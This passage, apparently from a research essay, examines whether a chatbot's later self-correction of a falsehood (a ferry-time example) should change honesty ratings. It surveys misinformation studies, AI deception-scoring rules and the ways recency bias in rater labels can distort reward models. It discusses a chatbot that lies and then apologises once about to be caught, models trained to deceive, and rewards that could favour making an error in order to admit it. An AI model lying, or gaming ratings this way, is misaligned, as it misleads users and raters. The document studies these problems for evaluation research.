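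The other explanation is that people build a mental model of what caused what, and the correction removes a cause without replacing it. Without the cylinders, nothing explains the explosions, so people return to the only explanation they have, even though they know it is wrong. This would explain why corrections usually work better when they supply another cause, such as arson. In their 2018 experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers told one group about arson right after the correction, but they couldn't tell whether this helped because the groups were so small, with 25 people told about arson and 21 given only the correction.

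The ferry correction replaces eight o'clock with six, and it leaves nothing unexplained because nothing else in the conversation depends on the boat leaving at eight. A debugging session could be much more like the fire. A chatbot might blame a faulty software library for three error messages at turn 2, then say at turn 5 that the library is fine without saying what is wrong. The user would still have three unexplained errors and may well keep suspecting the library.

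If retrieval is the problem, a correction's wording should matter. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a correction reduced the falsehood's influence more when it repeated the original claim than when it gave only the new information. "I told you eight o'clock, but the last ferry leaves at six" should therefore work better than "The last ferry leaves at six", because it shows the reader which time to discard.

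Wong and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading pairs of news-style articles. Retractions were associated with more processing effort, so the students evidently didn't skim them. Better readers were less influenced by the retracted information. But students in a laboratory may read more carefully than paid raters, so some raters could miss a brief correction.

Explaining why a falsehood arose seems to add little to the effect of correcting it. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) recruited 365 people to read the fire story as a series of social media posts. Some read that the claim about paint and gas was false, others that it was an honest mistake, and others that it was a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced reliance on the claim, with no evidence of a difference between them.

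A study by Green and Donahue, which Connor Desai and Reimers describe, measured readers' opinions of a report's author as well as their beliefs about the story. Readers thought worse of the author's character if the author had made the report up than if the author had made a mistake, but the false report influenced their beliefs equally in both cases.

### Does it help to put the truth last?

If people gave the most weight to what they read last, a correction should work best when it puts the fact after the myth. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) tested this in four experiments in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on human-caused climate change. They later read a correction that stated the myth and then the fact, the fact and then the myth, or the fact alone.

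General beliefs about climate change barely differed between the three groups. On a five-point scale of accurate belief, the averages were 3.54 with the myth first, 3.64 with the fact first and 3.50 with the fact alone. The groups differed more when estimating the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, which the correction gave as 97%. People who read the fact first estimated 89% on average, compared with 77% for people who read the myth first, which is the opposite of what recency predicts. Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that this was a single question and may not be reliable. They conclude that the format made little difference across the four experiments.

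This is only a partial test of recency, because everyone in the first experiment read the misleading article before any version of the correction. The two orders differed only in whether the correction ended with the fact or with another mention of the myth.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues also describe two studies that did find a recency effect. In one, people who saw Instagram posts had fewer misconceptions about climate change when the correction followed the myth than when it came before. In the other, people read several possible causes of an event and then a retraction of one. The most recent cause tended to influence their reasoning most and was harder to retract than an earlier one. A false ferry time given at turn 5 and corrected at turn 6 might therefore be harder to correct than one given at turn 2, even though the correction follows immediately.

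### What happens after a delay

The effect of a correction fades over time. Leaving aside the dispute in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the clearest figures come from *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), which measured people's reliance on misinformation either immediately or after a delay. The effects below are partial eta squared values, roughly the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside.

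| | Tested straight away | Tested after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of reading the correction | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Effect of reading the misinformation | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The effects of the misinformation and the correction both shrank over the delay, but the correction's shrank more. Afterward, the correction's estimated effect was half that of the misinformation, although the margins of error overlap.

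Telling a correction as a story, with characters and a sequence of events, doesn't seem to make it more effective. *You don't have to tell a story!* (Ecker, Butler and Hamby, 2020) reports three experiments, with 2,279 people in total, in which corrections told as stories worked no better than plain factual ones. Some people were tested immediately and others two days later.

Raters who score a conversation immediately do so when a correction's effect is strongest, but the user may have to remember the ferry time several days later. A rater could reasonably conclude that turn 5 repaired the mistake, while the user remembers only some confusion about the last boat and arrives at eight, the wrong time given earlier.

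### Retracted allegations about a person

People who rate honesty are judging a speaker, so experiments on impressions of people may be a better guide than experiments on fires. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), about 300 people in each of three experiments read 27 mostly neutral statements about a man called John. The thirteenth statement was an accusation, except in the control group, where it was neutral. For some of the people who read the accusation, the nineteenth statement retracted it. Everyone then rated John's likability from 1 to 7.

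The table compares their ratings with those of the control group:

| Accusation | Never retracted | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| John had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| John kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| John cut down his neighbours' tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the retracted dog-kicking accusation left a statistically significant effect. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the remaining effect on likability was a standardised coefficient of −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09. They describe the evidence as mixed.

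The first two experiments may be more consistent than they look. In both, the retraction removed about 80% of the damage. The dog-kicking accusation initially did twice as much damage as the affair, so its remaining fifth was large enough to detect. The tree experiment fits this reading less well, because no damage seems to have remained after the retraction.

*Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (2021) similarly reports that negative misinformation continued to affect people's attitudes after it was corrected, while positive misinformation didn't. This was because the negative misinformation had a larger effect at the start; the corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount. By the same reasoning, a corrected error about a drug dose might affect a rating more than a corrected error about a ferry time, even if raters discounted both equally.

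An earlier study by Mickelberg's group asked people for a new rating after each statement about John. It found no lasting effect of retracted accusations, including the one about the dog. The researchers suspected that repeated ratings had drawn attention to the most recent information, the retraction, so the 2025 study asked for ratings only at the end. The dog-kicking result fits their suspicion, but the other two results don't. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to a rating method.

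In these experiments, John's acquaintances accuse him and the retraction clears him, so a rater who believes it has no reason left to mark him down. When a chatbot corrects its own falsehood, a rater who believes the correction knows that the chatbot said something untrue in turn 2. Retracted accusations barely affected how people judged John, but a chatbot's corrected falsehood may still lower its honesty rating.

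### When the chatbot corrects itself

The experiment closest to the ferry conversation is in Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026). They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed to be friendly. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed it. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a webpage.

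All the measures used seven-point scales:

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but people trusted Drew about 0.8 points more (a standardised difference of about 0.6) when Drew had made the correction. This difference in trust remained in several kinds of statistical test. Judging from the reported statistics, the analysis included 102 people, or about 34 per group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in belief.

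Sen and Lee found that people trusted Drew more when Drew admitted the error than when someone else pointed it out. They also conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It had no group in which Drew made no error and none in which the error went uncorrected, and nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the correction. Trust might have fallen from 6.5 before the error to 5.6 after the admission.

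Recency could account for part of that advantage. When people filled in the questionnaire, those corrected by Drew had just heard Drew reason through the evidence with them, while those in the expert group had last talked to Dr. Kerry. A little more small talk with Drew in every group would have served the same purpose as the neutral turns described earlier.

Participants' comments suggest that the admission itself also mattered. One said Drew seemed more honest for being willing to check and correct statements, but one in the expert group decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me!" Both had heard a similar falsehood from the same chatbot, and who corrected it seems to have affected whether they saw it as a mistake or a lie. These are individual comments, however, and the questionnaire had no separate score for honesty.

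Someone reading the transcript might react less strongly than these users did. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had disclosed more about themselves in the conversation changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). The other groups showed no such correlation. A rater has told the chatbot nothing and has no relationship with it to protect. But the chatbot hasn't misled the rater personally either, so the rater may find the mistake easier to forgive.

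Sen and Lee also cite a study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people found agents that corrected their own errors more capable and humanlike than agents that made no errors. If raters of transcripts reacted the same way, the ferry conversation could score higher than an otherwise identical one in which the chatbot said six o'clock from the start.

### Apologies and repeated mistakes

Studies of robots are less encouraging about admissions. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) describes the overall evidence on apologies, denials, explanations and promises as mixed. In Esterwood's own experiments, people worked with a simulated robot that sometimes fetched the wrong box. After three mistakes, none of the four responses fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or its integrity (how honest and principled it seemed), and denials did worst.

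Another of these experiments measured trust after each mistake, and the robot's responses significantly affected it only after the second. People lost time and points through the robot's errors, but it hadn't told them anything false. Still, the results suggest that people may accept one admission like "I was wrong about the ferry" but grow tired of the third or fourth. Sen and Lee tested only a single error.

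When nobody corrects an AI advisor's errors, trust in it may not fall at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5 as an advisor. In the first four discussions, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer.

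In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after every discussion. In the fifth discussion, an advisor that had been right in the first four persuaded 95% of them, while one that had been wrong in all four persuaded 61%. In a second experiment without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students in those experiments had felt unsure about the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, the previously reliable advisor talked 67% of students out of the right answer, compared with 21% for the unreliable one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

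The feedback in these experiments works like an outside correction, because it exposes the advisor's error without the advisor admitting it. This feedback clearly lowered trust. The experiments can't show whether an advisor that admitted each mistake would have kept more trust.

Knowing that a speaker was wrong is different from knowing whether it was dishonest. After four of the unreliable advisor's errors were exposed, students rated it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things, so they had noticed the errors. On average, they then rated the likelihood that it had been mistaken at 5.7 and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for the wrong answers, and it could have answered correctly.

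For raters judging honesty, a correction could fill this gap in the evidence. An admission such as "My earlier answer was wrong" suggests a mistake rather than a lie, because a speaker trying to deceive would have little reason to make it. But a rater who takes the chatbot's own account at face value could be fooled by a system that lies and then apologises when the user is about to find out.

### How both predictions can hold

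Recency and continued influence mostly don't contradict each other, because they concern different judgments. If the latest information weighs most, the admission at turn 5 should dominate a reader's judgment. Under continued influence, the false time at turn 2 should linger in the reader's mind.

A reader could give the chatbot the top rating for admitting its error and, a week later, repeat to a friend the false claim that the last boat leaves at eight. The reader rates the speaker while the admission is fresh, but recalls the boat time after the correction has faded. Other research also suggests that people's opinion of a source can change separately from their beliefs. Sen and Lee's results show that trust can differ between groups whose beliefs changed by similar amounts, and Green and Donahue's readers changed their opinion of an author without changing what they believed about the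 story.

Continued influence may even help the speaker, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect a corrected falsehood to keep lowering an honesty rating. In the fire experiments, people kept relying on the false claim after it was corrected. A rater who still half believes that the ferry leaves at eight has less reason to hold turn 2 against the chatbot, because the statement seems less false. The rating falls only if the rater remembers that the chatbot said something untrue, and the fire experiments don't measure how long people hold that against a speaker.

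With John, the two kinds of memory push opinion in the same direction, because the lingering belief that he kicked a dog is itself a reason to dislike him. Results on retracted accusations therefore apply poorly to a chatbot that gets a timetable wrong. They would apply more directly if the chatbot had falsely accused the ferry captain of being drunk. Readers might then think worse of the captain even after the retraction, whatever they thought of the chatbot.

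When raters score a transcript right after reading it, the admission seems more likely than any lingering belief in the falsehood to affect the honesty rating. Corrections affect belief most strongly right after people read them, and people who had just heard Drew admit an error trusted Drew more than people who had learned of it elsewhere. This is an inference from findings about belief and trust, and it may not hold when a chatbot has to correct itself repeatedly.

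The effect of a correction also depends on whether the rater already had the timetable, since a rater without it learns of the falsehood only from the admission. The same correction could raise the honesty score that an informed rater gives and lower the score that an uninformed rater gives, so an average over both might show no effect.

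## Should a later correction change the honesty score?

Researchers who write scoring rules for AI systems disagree about this. The ferry conversation fails under some rules because of the false time at turn 2 and passes under others because of the correction at turn 5. A rater who gives the conversation top marks may therefore be giving too much weight to what they read last, or following one of the more lenient rules.

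### Rules that ignore the correction

In *ASSERT*, the auditing method from Microsoft researchers, a model judge compares a transcript with reference facts, which could include a ferry timetable, and applies ten criteria. Six prohibit certain behaviors, such as making a materially false claim or inventing a source. The other four require certain behaviors when the situation calls for them, including correcting an earlier misrepresentation. A transcript fails if it breaks any criterion that applies.

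A false claim is material if correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. The ferry time easily meets this test, so the transcript fails at turn 2. Because of the admission at turn 5, the chatbot doesn't break a second criterion, but breaking one is enough to fail. If the chatbot had said at turn 2 that it wasn't sure of the time and that the user should check, the judge might have found no firm claim to mark as false.

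*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) applies a similar principle to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A simulated user and the model being tested exchange ten messages, and a model judge scores the conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 (the worst failure). The most severe episode sets the score, and a later hedge or apology doesn't lower it. The ferry error wouldn't count as sycophancy, because the user never showed a preference for eight o'clock, but raters could treat falsehoods the same way.

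A FIGS score can still get worse later in the conversation. A model that overpraises the user in one clause gets a 2, while a model that returns to an unsupported verdict after pushback can get a 4. The scoring therefore still gives a model a reason to stop after one slip, though not to apologise. As an exception, a conversation can still get a 1 if the model's first reply contains a script for the user to make public and later replies explicitly withdraw it. That seems reasonable if the user hasn't published anything yet.

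The main argument for ignoring corrections is that the user may act before the correction arrives. After turn 2, the user could book a table on the island for half past six and pay a deposit. By turn 5, they must either forfeit the deposit or miss the boat home. A rater who reads the whole transcript in three minutes can easily miss this, because the transcript may not show that two hours passed between the false answer and the correction.

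But if the verdict is the same either way, the chatbot gains nothing by admitting an error.

Failing a transcript for any one fault also makes long conversations look worse. *ASSERT* describes the same problem with long lists of criteria. If a judge wrongly marks each criterion as broken with probability α, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly failing a transcript with k criteria is

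1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 2% and ten criteria, the judge would fail about 18% of faultless transcripts. The same formula also applies to real errors. A chatbot that makes a material error in 2% of its replies would fail 11% of six-reply conversations and 64% of fifty-reply ones, even if it corrected every error in the next reply.

### Counting only what is still false at the end

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. A model judge compares what the agent told the user with a record of what the agent saw and did. The judge lists each misleading event and notes whether the agent had put it right by its final report. Only unresolved events count towards a verdict of deception.

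The correction has to address the misunderstanding itself. "The last ferry leaves at six, not eight" does this, so the ferry conversation passes. A general warning such as "Ferry times can change, so check before you travel" would not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues adopted this rule so that a mistake the agent later disclosed would not count the same as a false claim it never corrected. The rule suits their setting because people who delegate a task often see only the agent's account of it. If an agent writes midway through a task that it has sent an email, but its final report says the email failed, the user may never have believed the false claim. In an ordinary chat, though, the user reads each reply as it arrives. By turn 5, the user has had three turns to rely on the wrong ferry time.

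The rule is also lenient towards a chatbot that lies until somebody catches it. For example, a chatbot might know that the last boat leaves at six but say eight. If the user later mentions that a sign at the harbour lists six, and the chatbot admits that this is right, the transcript passes because the false claim has been corrected. Most people would probably judge this differently from a mistake the chatbot noticed and corrected unprompted.

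Zhang and colleagues' judge records every misleading event, the turn where it happened, and whether the agent resolved it. Researchers could therefore count the same events under both rules and publish both figures, which would be more useful than either alone.

### When a test counts the correction as a fault

Some tests of sycophancy penalize a model for changing its answer even when the new answer is better. Pulipaka and colleagues show this by rerunning parts of two earlier tests.

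SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. It counts switches from wrong to right and from right to wrong as sycophancy, but also reports the two separately. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the test with 400 questions, and a model grader flagged 40 replies to the strongest challenge as sycophantic. They then read the 20 of these that their own judge had cleared. In nine, the model had corrected a wrong answer. In the other 11, it had kept a right answer and the grader had flagged it by mistake.

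SYCON Bench, by Hong and colleagues (2025), counts how often a model changes sides in an argument. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its method to 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. The method recorded a change of side in 25 of them, and the FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those. This test isn't entirely fair, because Hong and colleagues didn't design SYCON Bench for such conversations. But it shows how easily a measure of consistency can penalise a model for changing its position in response to valid evidence.

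Human raters could make the same mistake. Someone who notices only that the chatbot said eight and then six might mark it down for changing its story.

### What the model believed and what the user believes

The rules described so far are based on what the model said. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also takes belief into account, defining a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false when making it. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, but the model must hold the belief in the conversation where it makes the statement, so knowing the right answer in some other context isn't enough.

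By this definition, turn 5 can't change the verdict on turn 2. If the chatbot believed that the boat left at eight, it made an honest mistake, whether or not it later corrected itself. If it believed that the boat left at six, it lied, even if it later admitted this.

Most people care a great deal whether a false statement is a mistake or a lie, but raters, who normally see only the replies, can rarely tell which they are looking at. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models whose private written reasoning revealed a hidden belief, and tested four lie detectors on them. Three of the detectors, which used the models' internal activity or the probabilities they gave to words, scored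 between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.50. The fourth, a model judge that read the private reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

It is easier to establish what a model had seen than what it believed. In *AgentDecept*, an agent writes each message before it gets the results of any action in that message, so a result from turn t can show what the agent knew from turn t + 1 onwards, but not at turn t. Zhang and colleagues require evidence of earlier knowledge to label something as concealment or evasive wording, but not to label it as an explicit false claim.

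Suppose the ferry chatbot said eight o'clock at turn 2, before its timetable lookup had returned the correct time of six. It had the right time by turns 3 and 4 but went on to packing and lunch without mentioning the error. Its correction at turn 5 seems slow, and its earlier silence looks like concealment. A rater who sees only the replies can't distinguish this chatbot from one that discovered the error at turn 5 and admitted it at once.

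A researcher can also define deception by its effect on the user, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their measure of belief misalignment. A correction then counts only to the extent that the user believes it. The chatbot's score depends partly on luck, because the chatbot gets credit if the user happens to read the harbour sign and learns the right time. The score also depends on when someone checks the user's belief, since the effect of a correction can fade.

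### Four verdicts on the ferry conversation

The table applies four of these rules to the ferry conversation and three variations on it. The rater has the timetable in every case.

In the original version, the chatbot says the last boat leaves at eight, believes it, and corrects itself at turn 5. In the second version, it makes the same mistake and never mentions the boat again. The third is the same as the second, except that the user reads the right time on the harbour sign. In the fourth, the chatbot knows the right time from the start, says eight anyway, and admits it at turn 5.

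| Version | Fail for any material falsehood | Fail for a falsehood left uncorrected | Fail if the chatbot knew it was false | Fail if the user ends up misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake, corrected | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mistake, never corrected | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Mistake, user reads the sign | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Lie, admitted later | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

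The first column follows *ASSERT*, the second follows Zhang and colleagues, and the third uses Cooney and colleagues' definition. The last column uses a simplified version of Abdulhai and colleagues' approach.

None of the four conversations gets the same verdict under every rule. The original passes under three rules, and the last version passes under two even though the chatbot lied in it. Counting false replies doesn't distinguish the versions, because each has one false reply out of six.

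The right choice depends on what the score is for. If people will act on each answer as they get it, as they might with medical advice, there is a good case for failing any material falsehood. A company checking whether its agents file accurate reports can reasonably look at what remains false at the end. The rule about belief is the only one of the four that separates lies from mistakes, but it needs evidence that a transcript rarely contains. I would be wary of combining all four into a single score, because two people could interpret the same 3 out of 5 very differently.

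### How much other scoring choices matter

*ASSERT* includes an experiment on how far such choices can change a reported deception rate. The system under test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, held 120 conversations with a simulated user, played by xAI's Grok 4.3. The conversations used scenarios that might prompt misleading answers. For example, the user might state something false or challenge an earlier answer.

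With GPT-5.5 also acting as the judge, 82% of the transcripts passed. The pass rate ranged from 81% to 83% when it rescored the same transcripts five times, and from 82% to 87% on new conversations generated from the same scenarios. Changing the judge made a larger difference. On the original 120 transcripts, the pass rate was 80% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 95% with Grok 4.3.

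GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed transcripts at similar rates, but they often failed different ones. Both failed 10 of the 120 transcripts, and only one of them failed another 26. Opus 4.7 more often penalized mild concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often penalized plain factual errors, like the one in the ferry conversation.

The judges also disagreed when they gave each transcript one overall verdict, so the detailed criteria don't explain all of the disagreement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each passed 84% of the transcripts but disagreed with each other on 20 of them. Grok 4.3 passed 99%.

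The pass rate also depended on how much evidence was required to mark a fault. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, about 80% of the transcripts passed when any plausible evidence was enough, and more than 90% passed when the evidence had to be direct and unambiguous.

These differences are large enough to change which system looks most honest:

| System tested | Passed by GPT-5.5 | Passed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Passed by Grok 4.3 |
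|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first. Favouritism could explain this, but so could each model applying the same idea of what counts as misleading when it answers and when it judges.

The experiment did not vary the rule on corrections, so it can't show how much that rule matters. But forgiving corrected falsehoods could only turn fails into passes, so the original pass rate of 82% would become something between 82% and 100%, depending on how many of the failing transcripts included corrections of all their falsehoods.

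*ASSERT* does test one change that could give corrections some influence, which is to fail a transcript only if it breaks most of the criteria that apply. Suppose only two criteria apply to the ferry conversation, one against false claims and one requiring corrections. The chatbot would pass if it corrected its false claim, because it would break only one of the two, and fail if it didn't. But the same change would also let some transcripts with other faults pass, so a shift in the overall pass rate wouldn't isolate the effect of corrections.

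All of the judges in *ASSERT* were models, and people might disagree more or less than those models did. When three people scored conversations with the FIGS scale, pairs of them gave the same score only a little over half the time, though they were within one point of each other for 92% of the sycophancy scores. They disagreed despite having a written scoring guide, so a fixed rule for corrections would probably reduce disagreement between raters but not remove it.

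People can also miss deception in problems that have a known right answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested human raters on three sets of deception-detection problems. The majority answer was right for 83% of the problems in one set, 73% in another and 42% in the third.

### Separating recency from the choice of rule

Suppose 100 raters read the original ferry conversation with the timetable beside them. Sixty think only uncorrected falsehoods matter and give it a 5 for honesty. The other forty think any material falsehood matters and give it a 2. The average is 3.8. If the chatbot had never corrected itself, all 100 would have given it a 2. The correction therefore raises the average by 1.8 points, although nobody gave the later turns extra weight for coming later.

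A researcher who sees only the averages could easily mistake this for a recency effect. To identify recency in ratings of corrected falsehoods, the researcher has to first set a rule for how corrections affect the score, then check that raters understand it.

If the instructions say that any material falsehood counts in full, the correction should not change the score. A higher score for the corrected version would be an error, but not necessarily a recency effect, since raters may just be reluctant to penalize an assistant that admits a mistake. Moving neutral turns from before the correction to after it, as in the experiment described earlier, would help separate the two explanations.

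If only uncorrected falsehoods count, the correction should raise the score by the same amount whether one reply follows it or six. If raters give more credit for a correction near the end, that would suggest a recency effect. Under the rule about the chatbot's beliefs, a correction should matter only if it gives the rater evidence of what the chatbot believed at turn 2.

The rule about the user's beliefs is the hardest to use for this purpose. A rater might reasonably expect the user to remember a correction better if it comes at the very end. A higher score for a late correction could then reflect a sensible prediction about the user's memory, even though it would look exactly like a recency effect in the data.

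The exchange test on uncorrected falsehoods avoids most of these difficulties, because the first three rules in the table all produce the same result wherever the falsehood appears. Researchers would only have to tell raters not to guess what the user will remember.

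## What does the bias do to a model trained on the labels?

Training turns the raters' labels into a reward that keeps whatever weighting the raters used. If they give endings too much weight, the model can get more reward from ending a conversation well than from starting it honestly.

The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every conversation has a hidden reward, r. The chance that a rater prefers conversation B to conversation A depends only on the gap between their rewards:

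P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the rewards are equal, B wins half the time. If B leads by one point, it wins 73% of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, describe how developers fit such a reward model. They add a layer to a language model so that it reads a conversation and outputs a single number, then adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If B wins a share p of its comparisons with A, the best-fitting gap is

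r(B) − r(A) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Nothing in this calculation separates what raters value from how they misjudge. A bias that moves p moves the reward with it.

### Two transcripts

Suppose transcript A has turn scores of 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, and transcript B, which opens with a falsehood and ends very well, has 1, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Suppose also that each transcript's reward is a weighted average of its turn scores.

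| Weight on the last turn | Reward for A | Reward for B | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 3.83 | 3.67 | 46% |
| Three times the others | 3.63 | 4.00 | 59% |

The preference reverses once the last turn has more than 1.5 times the weight of each other turn, so a fairly mild recency effect could be enough.

With the triple weight, each extra point on the last reply adds 0.375 to the reward, and each extra point on any other reply adds 0.125. Replacing B's false opening with a good answer would raise that reply's score from 1 to 4 and add 0.375 to the reward, the same as improving a last reply from 4 to 5. With equal weights, fixing the opening would add three times as much as improving the last reply.

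A true opening still scores higher than a false one when the rest of the conversation is the same, so this alone doesn't reward falsehoods. The incentive is worse if the false opening makes the good ending possible. Suppose raters gave B's last reply a 5 because the chatbot admitted its error, and that a chatbot with nothing to admit would have scored 4 on every turn. The error-free conversation would score 4.00 overall, the same as B. If the last turn weighed more than three times as much as the others, the chatbot would score higher by making the error and admitting it at the end.

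Training can also turn a modest preference into a strong habit. *Regressing the Relative Future* gives a standard formula for how a reward changes a model's choices:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × expected reward)

The constant η controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. For illustration, we set η to 10, treat each transcript as a single choice, and assume the model was equally likely to produce either. The triple weight then makes B about 43 times as likely as A, whereas equal weights would make A about five times as likely as B.

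### Why random positions don't help

Developers can largely neutralise position bias by showing the two candidates in random order. Suppose raters weigh the turns equally but add 0.5 to the reward of whichever transcript they read second. Without that bonus, transcript A would win 54.2% of comparisons. With it, A wins 66.1% when read second and 41.7% when read first, which averages to 53.9% under random ordering. The model therefore learns a slightly smaller reward gap, 0.157 instead of 0.167, but still ranks A higher.

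Position bias still makes individual labels wrong in both directions, so it acts as noise, and the developer needs more labels to detect a small difference.

Recency within a transcript has no equivalent remedy, because the last turn is last in every copy that raters see. If all raters give that turn triple weight, collecting more labels won't remove the bias, just as adding raters doesn't remove it when they all hear the same reply second. B's share of wins would still center on 59%, usually falling within about ten percentage points of it with 100 labels and within one point with 10,000.

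### Training on the final reply

When raters choose between two versions of the last reply, the shared earlier turns cancel out of the Bradley-Terry formula, no matter how much weight raters give them. This keeps recency bias across turns out of the labels.

The same cancellation removes any penalty for an earlier falsehood. In the ferry conversation, a rater who has the timetable would prefer a turn 5 that admits the mistake to one that repeats eight o'clock. Training on that choice teaches the model to correct the error but does not discourage the false answer at turn 2. Li and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and pairs that differ only in the final turn.

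One solution is to turn a conversation with n replies into n training samples, each ending at a different reply, as *EngGPT2* (2026) describes for a language model's preference training. A judge would then compare the false answer at turn 2 directly with a true one, but still couldn't see how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

The earlier turns also often come from a different model, so a chatbot may learn to respond well to another model's mistakes but handle its own badly. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with mathematics problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. As they trained a model on a fixed set of corrections, it got better at correcting the original model's first answers but considerably worse at correcting its own new ones.

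### Training on the whole conversation

Comparing complete conversations lets a reward reflect the consequences of early replies. Shani and colleagues tested this in 2024 with one language model playing a teacher and another playing a student. They used multi-turn preference optimisation to train the teacher on choices between finished lessons. For comparison, they trained other teachers on choices between single replies, which a judge assessed by their likely effect on the conversation.

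The judge preferred lessons from the best whole-conversation method to lessons from the single-reply method more than 90% of the time for the larger teacher model (3 billion parameters) and 72% of the time for the smaller one (770 million).

But Google's Gemini Ultra provided both the training preferences and these final verdicts. If it gave too much weight to how lessons ended, a teacher that had learned to end lessons well would look like a success. Gemini's instructions included "do not let the order of interactions affect your answer", but this refers to the order of the two lessons, not of the turns within them. The experiment shows that the teacher learned what the judge preferred, but not whether the judge weighed the turns fairly.

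*Regressing the Relative Future* introduced another method that year, called REFUEL. It picks a turn at random, has the current model write two replies at that point, and continues both conversations to the end with a simulated user. An existing reward model scores the finished conversations, and REFUEL attributes the difference in their scores to the two replies. Early turns therefore get as much direct training as late ones, and the model trains on its own conversations.

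Any recency bias in the reward still carries over to REFUEL. Transcripts A and B split at turn 1, so with the triple weight REFUEL would assign B's false opening 0.375 more than A's true one. Over many pairs, chance differences in the endings would average out. The true opening would then have an advantage of 0.375, compared with 0.5 under equal weights, unless false openings tended to lead to better endings.

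Several newer methods try to identify which turn earned the final reward. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, warns that a reward given only at the end can credit the last step too much or earlier decisions too little. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) add in *TRACE* that when an AI agent fails a long task, training on the outcome alone penalises its useful early actions as much as the mistake. They instead reward each action by how much it raises the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the known correct answer. For emotional-support conversations, *MICA* (2026) combines each reply's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it. *EIBench* (2026) also adds rewards for individual turns, based on changes in a simulated person's state.

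These methods divide credit among the turns but don't remove recency bias from the labels, so even a perfect division of a biased score is still biased. Rewards for individual turns reduce this bias only if they come from a less biased source, such as a known answer. A timetable could provide the answer to the ferry question, but there is no similar source for judging whether a reply was tactful.

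Human labels give some support to working turn by turn. In *InterMT*, the 2025 project on conversations with text and images, models predicted human preferences better when they learned from labels on single turns than from labels on whole conversations. Shani and colleagues instead tested the conversations that a trained model went on to produce, so the two results are compatible. Labels on single turns may be easier to predict but still leave out what matters over a whole conversation.

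### The layout of the labelling task

*Annotation Sensitivity*, published in 2023, measured how the layout of a labelling task affected models trained on the labels. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for marking hate speech and offensive language in the same 3,000 tweets. One layout put both questions on one screen. The other four asked them separately and varied which came first, either for each tweet or for a whole batch.

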